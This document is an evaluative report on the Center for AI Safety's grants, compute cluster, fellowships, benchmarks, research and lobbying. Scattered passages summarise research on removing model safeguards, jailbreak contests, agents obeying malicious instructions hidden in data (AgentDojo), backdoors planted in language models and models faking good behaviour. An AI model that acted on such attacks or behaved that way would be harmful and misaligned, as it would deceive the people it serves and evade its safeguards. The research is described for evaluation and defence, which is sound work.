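An average project's share of the 2023 cluster was about 32,600 GPU-hours, equivalent to running an eight-GPU machine continuously for five and a half months. Renting that much compute at Shadeform's prices would have cost roughly $72,000 to $85,000. This is a valuable gift to an academic lab, but how much it helped AI safety depends on the research it supported.

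Most of the papers that CAIS named in its two newsletters are clearly about safety. Several concern backdoors, also called trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training and triggers later. Others deal with attacks on chatbots' safeguards or with "unlearning", the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model. *The Reversal Curse* is less directly about safety. Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" doesn't automatically learn that B is A. This is basic research on how language models generalise, and it matters for safety because people need to understand that before they can predict what training will do.

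The longer list on the Center for AI Safety's cluster page also includes two works on ordinary computer security, a paper on detecting Android malware and a dataset for finding flaws in source code. CAIS can defend their inclusion, since *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, the research agenda it gives applicants as a guide, covers the use of machine learning for cyber defence. But a donor who read "AI safety research" in the newsletter might have expected something narrower.

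The same page lists CAIS's own work, including the attack paper, *Representation Engineering*, MACHIAVELLI and DecodingTrust. CAIS appears to have counted these papers twice in one newsletter, as its own research and among the cluster's 32 papers. CAIS can reasonably use its own cluster, but the total isn't a count of papers by outside academics alone. The 4,000 citations that CAIS reported for 2024 have the same limitation. They average about 37 per paper, and a few very well-known papers, some of them CAIS's own, could account for a large part of the total.

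Being on the list also doesn't show how much a project needed the cluster. Pranav Gade and colleagues used it to show that a few hundred dollars was enough to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2, so that the model refused fewer than 1% of harmful requests. According to CAIS, the result came up in the US Senate's AI Insight Forum discussions, which makes the paper one of the more influential on the page. But a few hundred dollars would also have paid for the final run on the open market. Although the earlier experiments surely cost more and the cluster was convenient, the project could probably have gone ahead without CAIS.

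### The 70% survey

CAIS's evidence that the cluster made a difference is the user survey, in which 70% of responding labs said their project would not have been possible "in its current scope" without the cluster. The other 30% said it had significantly accelerated their progress (Center for AI Safety, 2023).

CAIS published no response rate. If it rounded the 70% figure to the nearest whole percent, at least ten labs must have answered, because no smaller number could produce it. The figure could represent seven labs out of ten or 44 out of 63. Labs that didn't reply could change the result substantially. For example, if 30 of 63 labs had replied and 21 had given the stronger answer, the share among all 63 could be anywhere from 33%, if none of the others agreed, to 86%, if all of them did.

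The wording also favors the cluster. A lab that would have tested four models instead of five without the cluster could truthfully say that its project was impossible "in its current scope", which is a much weaker claim than saying the research would not have happened. The two reported answers add up to 100%, so either no lab thought the cluster made little difference or the survey didn't offer that option.

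Even a complete survey could be biased, because users have an incentive to praise a free service to the organisation that decides whether they keep it. They may also not know what they would have done without it, since they never had to look for an alternative. Labs that CAIS rejected would provide much better evidence. CAIS could ask them what they did instead and compare their publications with those of the labs it admitted. Neither year-end newsletter includes such a comparison.

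The cluster probably helped the larger projects substantially and the cheap ones only a little. That would still make it useful, but a donor can't tell from the 70% figure how many of the 32 papers would not exist without it.

### Closed to most newcomers

By 24 April 2025, CAIS had posted a notice on the application form that it was not accepting applications. Its cluster page listed one exception, for outside researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences. The page still gave the cluster's size as 256 A100s in 2025.

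Schmidt Sciences chose 27 projects for the first round of its AI Safety Science programme and offered them computing from CAIS and access to OpenAI's models. The Siebel School of Computing and Data Science's *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* confirms the arrangement for the two University of Illinois professors. Li was already a CAIS collaborator, as the senior researcher on DecodingTrust. Kang planned to test how well AI agents carry out complex cyberattacks.

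In 2023, CAIS chose the labs and provided the machines. Under the restriction, Schmidt Sciences made the first selection of new outside users in 2025, so it deserves some of the credit for whatever they publish. Full capacity is a sign of demand and may be why CAIS closed the application form. But the cluster was no longer as open as readers of the 2023 newsletter would have expected, and CAIS didn't mention any limit on applications in its December 2024 newsletter.

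The equipment was getting old too. A sample session in CAIS's user guide from 25 February 2025, two years after the cluster opened, shows an A100, a chip released about five years earlier. Its age hardly matters for studying the insides of smaller models, but is a greater handicap for training or running the largest freely available ones. CAIS still featured the cluster on its home page in November 2026.

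### Twelve philosophers and a law workshop

CAIS also ran a Philosophy Fellowship, in which a dozen academic philosophers spent seven months of 2023 on questions such as whether AI systems would seek power and whether they could have moral status. CAIS credited them with 21 research papers, three workshops at philosophy conferences, two books and a journal special issue.

Open Philanthropy's $1.43 million grant works out to about $119,000 for each of the twelve philosophers, but this is too high because the grant also paid for a workshop and competition prizes. Impala's extract of the tax return lists $1.2 million for all field-building outside the cluster in 2023, including the textbook, the law workshops and student scholarships. Even if all of that had gone to the fellowship, it would have cost $100,000 per philosopher that year, or $57,000 per paper. CAIS may also have paid some of the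 costs in 2022, when it launched the programme.

CAIS told supporters that the fellowship "greatly accelerates" the growth of AI safety into an interdisciplinary field. The best evidence for this is the special issue, which had received more than 30 papers by December 2023. Even if all twelve fellows submitted one, well over half could have come from other people. But these were submissions, not published articles, and some of those other people may already have been working on AI. The 21 papers are weaker evidence of a wider change, because the fellows were there to produce papers.

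The fellowship didn't become an annual programme in its original form. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* lists it among past projects. By 2026 CAIS was advertising a three-month AI and Society Fellowship on how institutions and policies could respond to advanced AI. This fellowship is shorter than the original and seems closer to policy.

CAIS also tried to interest lawyers. A three-day workshop drew 20 people, according to the newsletter, and some of them went on to found a consortium. In its tax return, CAIS counted 25 people, linked all of them to the consortium, and referred to "workshops" in the plural, so the larger number may include a second meeting or people who joined later.

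CAIS reported that 91% of respondents found the workshop very useful for meeting collaborators. With 20 or fewer respondents, only ten out of eleven rounds to 91%. So if the newsletter's attendance figure of 20 is right and each participant answered at most once, eleven people answered the question and nine did not.

Socials at machine-learning conferences reached more people with less effort. CAIS estimated that about 300 people attended each of two socials in 2023, and more than 200 in total attended two in 2024. In its 2023 tax return, CAIS reported over 1,000 researchers at conference events, a figure that must include other events or count some people more than once. In August 2024, 20 people, including 14 professors who work on hardware security, attended a workshop on how governments or companies might control the use of AI chips.

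### Students and a late textbook

The biggest mismatch between the newsletter and the tax return, about 100 students against 291, may arise because CAIS used similar names for two things. *Intro to ML Safety* was a programme with discussion groups, mentors and a small stipend. The *ML Safety Course* was the online material, which people could also study outside the programme. The newsletter figure covers the programme, while the return refers to the course. Both numbers can be right if the return includes people who took the course in other ways. They would still measure different things, since a student with a mentor and a stipend is more likely to finish than one working alone.

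CAIS then moved toward a less technical audience. In December 2023 it promised a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, for early 2024. Taylor & Francis published it in December 2024, most of a year late, which is common for academic books. CAIS announced the publication in its second newsletter without mentioning the earlier date. It called the book the first comprehensive AI safety textbook accessible to people outside machine learning, and quoted praise from Yoshua Bengio, who had signed CAIS's extinction statement in 2023.

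An online course based on the book had 240 participants in 2024. By November 2026 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was describing the course on its home page as "Training 1000+ future AI safety leaders", and had added an introductory course with the online teaching company Coursera. The growth is impressive for a subject that few universities taught in 2022, but calling the participants future leaders is only a hope. CAIS didn't report in its two year-end newsletters how many participants finished or how many were working on AI safety a year or two later. Those figures would be useful, preferably alongside the same figures for applicants who didn't get a place.

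### Prizes for safety tests

In March 2024, CAIS launched SafeBench, a competition that offered $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences for new benchmarks. CAIS reported 120 registered researchers that December. The competition closed in February 2025 with nearly 100 submissions, and CAIS announced eight winners that April in its newsletter issue *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*. Judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how much good would come from progress on it and how easily others could evaluate the results.

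Three benchmarks won $50,000 each. Cybench has 40 professional-level hacking challenges. AgentDojo uses 97 tasks and more than 600 security tests to measure whether AI agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the data they handle. BackdoorLLM compares ways of planting hidden behaviours in language models. The five winners of $20,000 cover attacks on real web applications, image-based jailbreaks, models that fake good behaviour, models' awareness of their own situation, and biological lab work. Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* and Invariant Labs, one of AgentDojo's developers, confirm two of the three $50,000 prizes.

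The winners are good evidence that CAIS can pick useful work. The US and British AI safety institutes and Anthropic had already used Cybench when CAIS announced the prizes, so the award can't have caused that use. AgentDojo's developers had presented it at NeurIPS in December 2024, before the competition closed. The prospect of a prize may have encouraged some teams to start or finish a benchmark, and $50,000 is a lot of money for a group of students. But for these two benchmarks, the prize mainly rewarded and publicised work that other people had already noticed. A better test of SafeBench's effect would be the benchmarks that researchers began because of it, including those that didn't win.

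## The 2024 report: safety benchmarks, model safeguards and legislation

In 2024, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) offered other researchers prizes for safety tests and also built its own. Its December newsletter listed six research projects: three benchmarks, two safeguards against misuse, and a paper arguing that many safety benchmarks don't really measure safety.

### Circuit breakers

A chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests can still write a harmful answer if someone gets past the refusal. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to disrupt the answer itself. They trained models with a penalty for similarity between new and original activations on harmful text, so that the internal states behind a harmful answer no longer led to it, and a penalty for differences on harmless text. A model trained this way may begin a dangerous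 answer and then produce nonsense.

Across ten test conditions, nine of them attacks, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for a Mistral model and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3. Scores on general ability fell by less than 1%, but the share of ordinary requests that Llama 3 refused rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. The chatbot tests covered only single exchanges. A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) found that the paper may have overestimated the models' robustness.

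CAIS told supporters that it took 20,000 attempts to jailbreak a model with circuit breakers in a competition with tens of thousands of dollars in prizes. This was presumably the contest held in September 2024 by Gray Swan AI, a company that sells protection for AI models. Somebody did get through, though the figure makes the defence sound near-perfect. The figure is hard to interpret because CAIS gave neither the number of contestants nor the number of attempts that ordinary models withstood. Five hundred contestants, for example, would reach 20,000 attempts with 40 tries each.

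It is still sensible to measure how much effort a jailbreak takes. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from UK AISI, Britain's state AI testing institute, describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed for two models released six months apart. However, the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

A model that doesn't know how to make a weapon can't explain it, even if someone gets past its refusals. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests for such knowledge without publishing it, using multiple-choice questions on closely related subjects, such as expert-level virology. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. At least two experts checked each question, and the set cost more than $200,000, or roughly $50 a question. The paper gives a total of 4,157 questions and CAIS's newsletter gives 3,668, so the team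 probably dropped some after an early version.

A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a high score doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because making a weapon also takes reasoning and practical skill. The public questions seem to work reasonably well as a proxy for more sensitive knowledge, since models scored about the same on them as on 122 biosecurity questions that the team withheld as too sensitive.

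The researchers also tried to remove hazardous knowledge from models, a process they call unlearning. They described a model as a novice in a subject in one prompt and as an expert in another, and compared its activations. They then trained the model to shift its activations toward the novice pattern on hazardous text while leaving those on ordinary text alone. The score of one small model, Zephyr-7B, fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biosecurity questions, where guessing gives 25%. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but it also lost much of its introductory knowledge of virology and computer security, which students and defenders need.

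*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, a paper from November 2026, still uses WMDP to compare unlearning methods, including one from the WMDP team. One of its two test models is again Zephyr-7B, so its results provide little evidence about removing knowledge from the largest current models.

Unlearning is less useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), which several CAIS researchers co-wrote, reports that earlier safeguards of this kind were easy to remove from such models. The paper's method repeatedly simulates an attacker who retrains the model, then adjusts the model so that the safeguard survives. The researchers tested it against up to 26 attacks and reported that it withstood hundreds of steps of retraining.

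They assumed an attacker with a limited computing budget, since anyone able to spend a large fraction of the original training cost could build an unprotected model instead. The newsletter left out this limit and said that adversaries "cannot remove the safeguards even after fine-tuning". That same month, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that the protection was less durable than the original tests suggested. The original paper shows progress on a problem that some researchers had thought hopeless, but a company could not safely rely on its method to release a dangerous model.

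### HarmBench and the government tests

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found that earlier researchers had used at least nine different set-ups to measure the success of attacks on chatbots, and that one neglected setting, the length of the answer being judged, could change an attack's success rate by up to 30%. They standardised such settings and collected 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images. They ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. No attack or defence worked well everywhere, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

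CAIS wrote that the US and UK AI Safety Institutes "relied on HarmBench" in testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The institutes' published report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) confirms that both used it. The US institute took all its harmful requests from three HarmBench categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, and illegal activities. The UK institute used the same three categories as one of four datasets. It had helped develop two of the others, and the fourth was a set of harmless science questions.

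Both institutes used HarmBench's questions only in the safeguards part of the evaluation, and they graded the answers with their own prompted language models rather than following the whole standardised procedure. "Relied on" is a fair description of the American safeguard test but slightly overstates the British test's use of HarmBench. Without an attack, Anthropic's model gave unhelpful answers to 98% of the American institute's harmful requests, but publicly known attacks, some slightly modified, got it to comply with most of them.

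HarmBench has become a standard reference. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still describes it as especially valuable for developing attacks and defences together. CAIS also told supporters that HarmBench's training method had outperformed earlier defences. This was true, but the circuit-breaker paper, published four months later, reports that the method generalised poorly to other attacks. Mistral trained with this method still complied with harmful requests in 31.7% of cases on average, compared with 9.8% with circuit breakers.

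### When a safety score measures ability

A company can make a model look safer just by making it more capable, if the safety test rewards general knowledge. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call this "safetywashing" in their paper of that name. To measure how common it is, they gathered the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They combined these into one "capabilities score", weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible (about 71%). They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, zero means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order.

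| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| HarmBench (three kinds of attack) | Resists harmful requests | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves well in text games | −49.9% |
| WMDP (three subjects) | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −81.1% to −87.5% |

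The TruthfulQA figure is about the same as the correlation between mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams. Ren and colleagues reported that around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. In the newsletter, this became a claim that "most" language-model benchmarks, including safety ones, track general ability. To the team's credit, the list of failures includes ETHICS, a dataset Hendrycks created with colleagues in 2020.

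CAIS's newer benchmarks pass, but WMDP is hardly separate from general ability. Its biosecurity score has a correlation of −87.5% with ability, which is stronger than TruthfulQA's but in the opposite direction. A company therefore can't improve its WMDP score by building a stronger model, which gives it an incentive to work on safety itself. HarmBench looks more independent of ability. But Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is any good, since a test that measured nothing would also have one.

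Their argument is harder on Humanity's Last Exam, the sixth project on the list, because that benchmark is openly a test of ability.

### Humanity's Last Exam

In December 2024, CAIS promised results in early 2025 from "the world's most challenging AI benchmark", and it published them in January. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, on subjects from category theory to the tendons of hummingbirds. CAIS built the test with Scale AI, a data company, and offered $500,000 in prizes for good questions. Contributors first tried each question on leading models. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models could not answer correctly, and these went on to expert review.

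The best model on the full test was OpenAI's o1, which scored 8.0%. The paper describes the low scores as "partially by design". o1 was one of the models used to screen the questions, so it mostly faced questions that it or its contemporaries had already got wrong. A newer model, o3-mini, scored 13.4% on the text-only part. The models' overconfidence was more informative than their scores. They gave wrong answers with high confidence, and their calibration errors were above 70%.

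FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, checked the exam's chemistry and biology questions in July 2025 and estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the official answers. The exam's organisers reviewed a similar subset and estimated expert disagreement at about 18%. The screening process probably made the problem worse, because it selected questions that models got wrong. When the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes the difficulty check and only the human reviewers can catch the error.

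Scores rose quickly anyway. *ReThinker*, a paper from February 2026, reports about 25.4% for Grok-4. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Tools such as web search help, so this score isn't directly comparable with the first 8%, but the improvement is still large for a period of under two years.

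The errors also limit the score a model can earn by answering correctly. If 18% of all the answers were wrong, a model that was always right would score only about 82%. The true share of wrong answers is probably lower, because mathematics, which makes up much of the exam, is easier to check. CAIS and Scale AI have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, reported a score of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*.

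CAIS justified the exam as a way for governments and researchers to track AI progress, and it has worked well for that. AI companies also compete on it and advertise their scores when they launch new models. Ren and colleagues had pointed out only months earlier that developers treat benchmarks as competitions. A charity worried about the speed of AI progress has to weigh the value of measuring that progress against the risk of encouraging it, and CAIS didn't discuss this trade-off with its donors.

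### The Action Fund in Washington

The CAIS Action Fund formed in July 2023. At its public launch a year later, a Democratic senator and a Republican congressman gave the keynotes. Its 2023 tax return, reproduced by Intellispect, lists income of $718,870 and spending of $139,139, which left about $580,000 at the end of the year. More than half of the spending was officers' pay. The return shows no payments to outside lobbying firms, but the fund's own staff may still have lobbied, because the return would record that work as wages.

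Almost everything in the newsletter's advocacy section happened in 2024, but CAIS did not tell supporters the fund's income or lobbying costs for that year. The fund's 2024 tax return would include its income, and the quarterly reports that lobbyists file with Congress would include its federal lobbying costs.

The fund's clearest claim of success was that it had "successfully advocated for $10M in funding for the US AI Safety Institute" by organising a bipartisan letter from members of Congress. In March 2024, Congress allowed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that housed the institute, to spend up to $10 million on it. The money had to come from NIST's budget, which Congress cut by about a tenth in the same law. The Biden administration had created the institute and wanted money for it, and Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, also took credit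 for the provision. The letter could well have helped, but the institute had such powerful supporters that it might have got the same amount anyway.

The fund and others organised a second letter, signed by more than 80 organisations, that asked Congress to fund all of NIST's AI work. This larger request failed because Congress never passed a normal spending law for 2025 and mostly extended the previous year's levels. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety".

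### California's SB 1047

The fund's most ambitious project was a California bill, SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. The fund co-sponsored it with Encode Justice, a youth organisation, and Economic Security California Action. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that helps to draft and promote it. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as attacks with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks causing $500 million in damage.

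OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. They argued that it would slow innovation, hurt open-weight models, or regulate at the state level what the federal government should handle. Anthropic first asked for changes. After Wiener made many of them, it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk supported the bill.

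CAIS listed "77% of California voters" as part of the coalition behind SB 1047 without naming the poll, which David Binder Research had conducted for CAIS. The pollster asked whether people supported a proposal requiring companies to test AI for safety risks, which is hard to oppose, and most respondents had presumably heard little about the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found only 28% support with a question that stressed a new state agency and heavy fines for small startups. That wording was worse, because the bill's cost threshold excluded almost every startup. The two polls mainly show that voters had no settled view of SB 1047, although they probably liked the general idea of safety testing.

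Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings. CAIS acknowledged the veto in its newsletter but didn't give his reasons.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed another Wiener bill, SB 53, after a group of experts he had appointed recommended more transparency from AI companies.

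| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish with redactions | Publish and follow, for the largest developers |
| Reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Required | Dropped |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Dropped |
| Yearly outside audit | Required from 2026 | Dropped |
| Reporting of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
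| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Plans for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047, the bill the Action Fund fought for. It kept the disclosure rules but dropped most of the rules on how companies must behave. The fund was not an official sponsor of SB 53, though the other two groups were. Still, SB 1047 helped make SB 53 possible by forcing companies to say which rules they could accept, and the fund deserves some of the credit for that.

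### The director's outside interests

In July 2024, the news site Pirate Wires reported that Hendrycks had a stake in Gray Swan, a company that tested and protected AI models. Because SB 1047 included outside audits, critics said he stood to profit from a law his own organisation was promoting. Hendrycks then gave up his equity and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same with their AI investments. The challenge was fair, since they had far more money at stake, but they weren't running a charity, and he gave up his shares only after the criticism.

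Selling the stake dealt with the financial conflict over the bill, but not with how CAIS described its research. The circuit-breaker paper has ten authors. Nine list Gray Swan as an affiliation and three list CAIS; Hendrycks and Andy Zou list both. The newsletter called the work "our research" and cited the jailbreaking contest without mentioning Gray Swan. Donors could reasonably have wanted to know that the publicity would benefit a business their charity's director had recently part-owned.

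Hendrycks has also advised Musk's xAI since 2023 and Scale AI since late 2024. He takes a symbolic salary of one dollar and holds no shares in either, which removes the obvious financial motive, but an unpaid adviser can still feel loyalty to a company or want to keep his access to it. These ties became a greater concern in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report and researchers at competing companies criticised it. Hendrycks responded that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the company had not published the results. He may have done more good inside xAI than by criticising it from outside. CAIS publicly called Anthropic, one of xAI's competitors, unsafe in November 2026, so it has good reason to tell donors about its director's ties to other AI companies.
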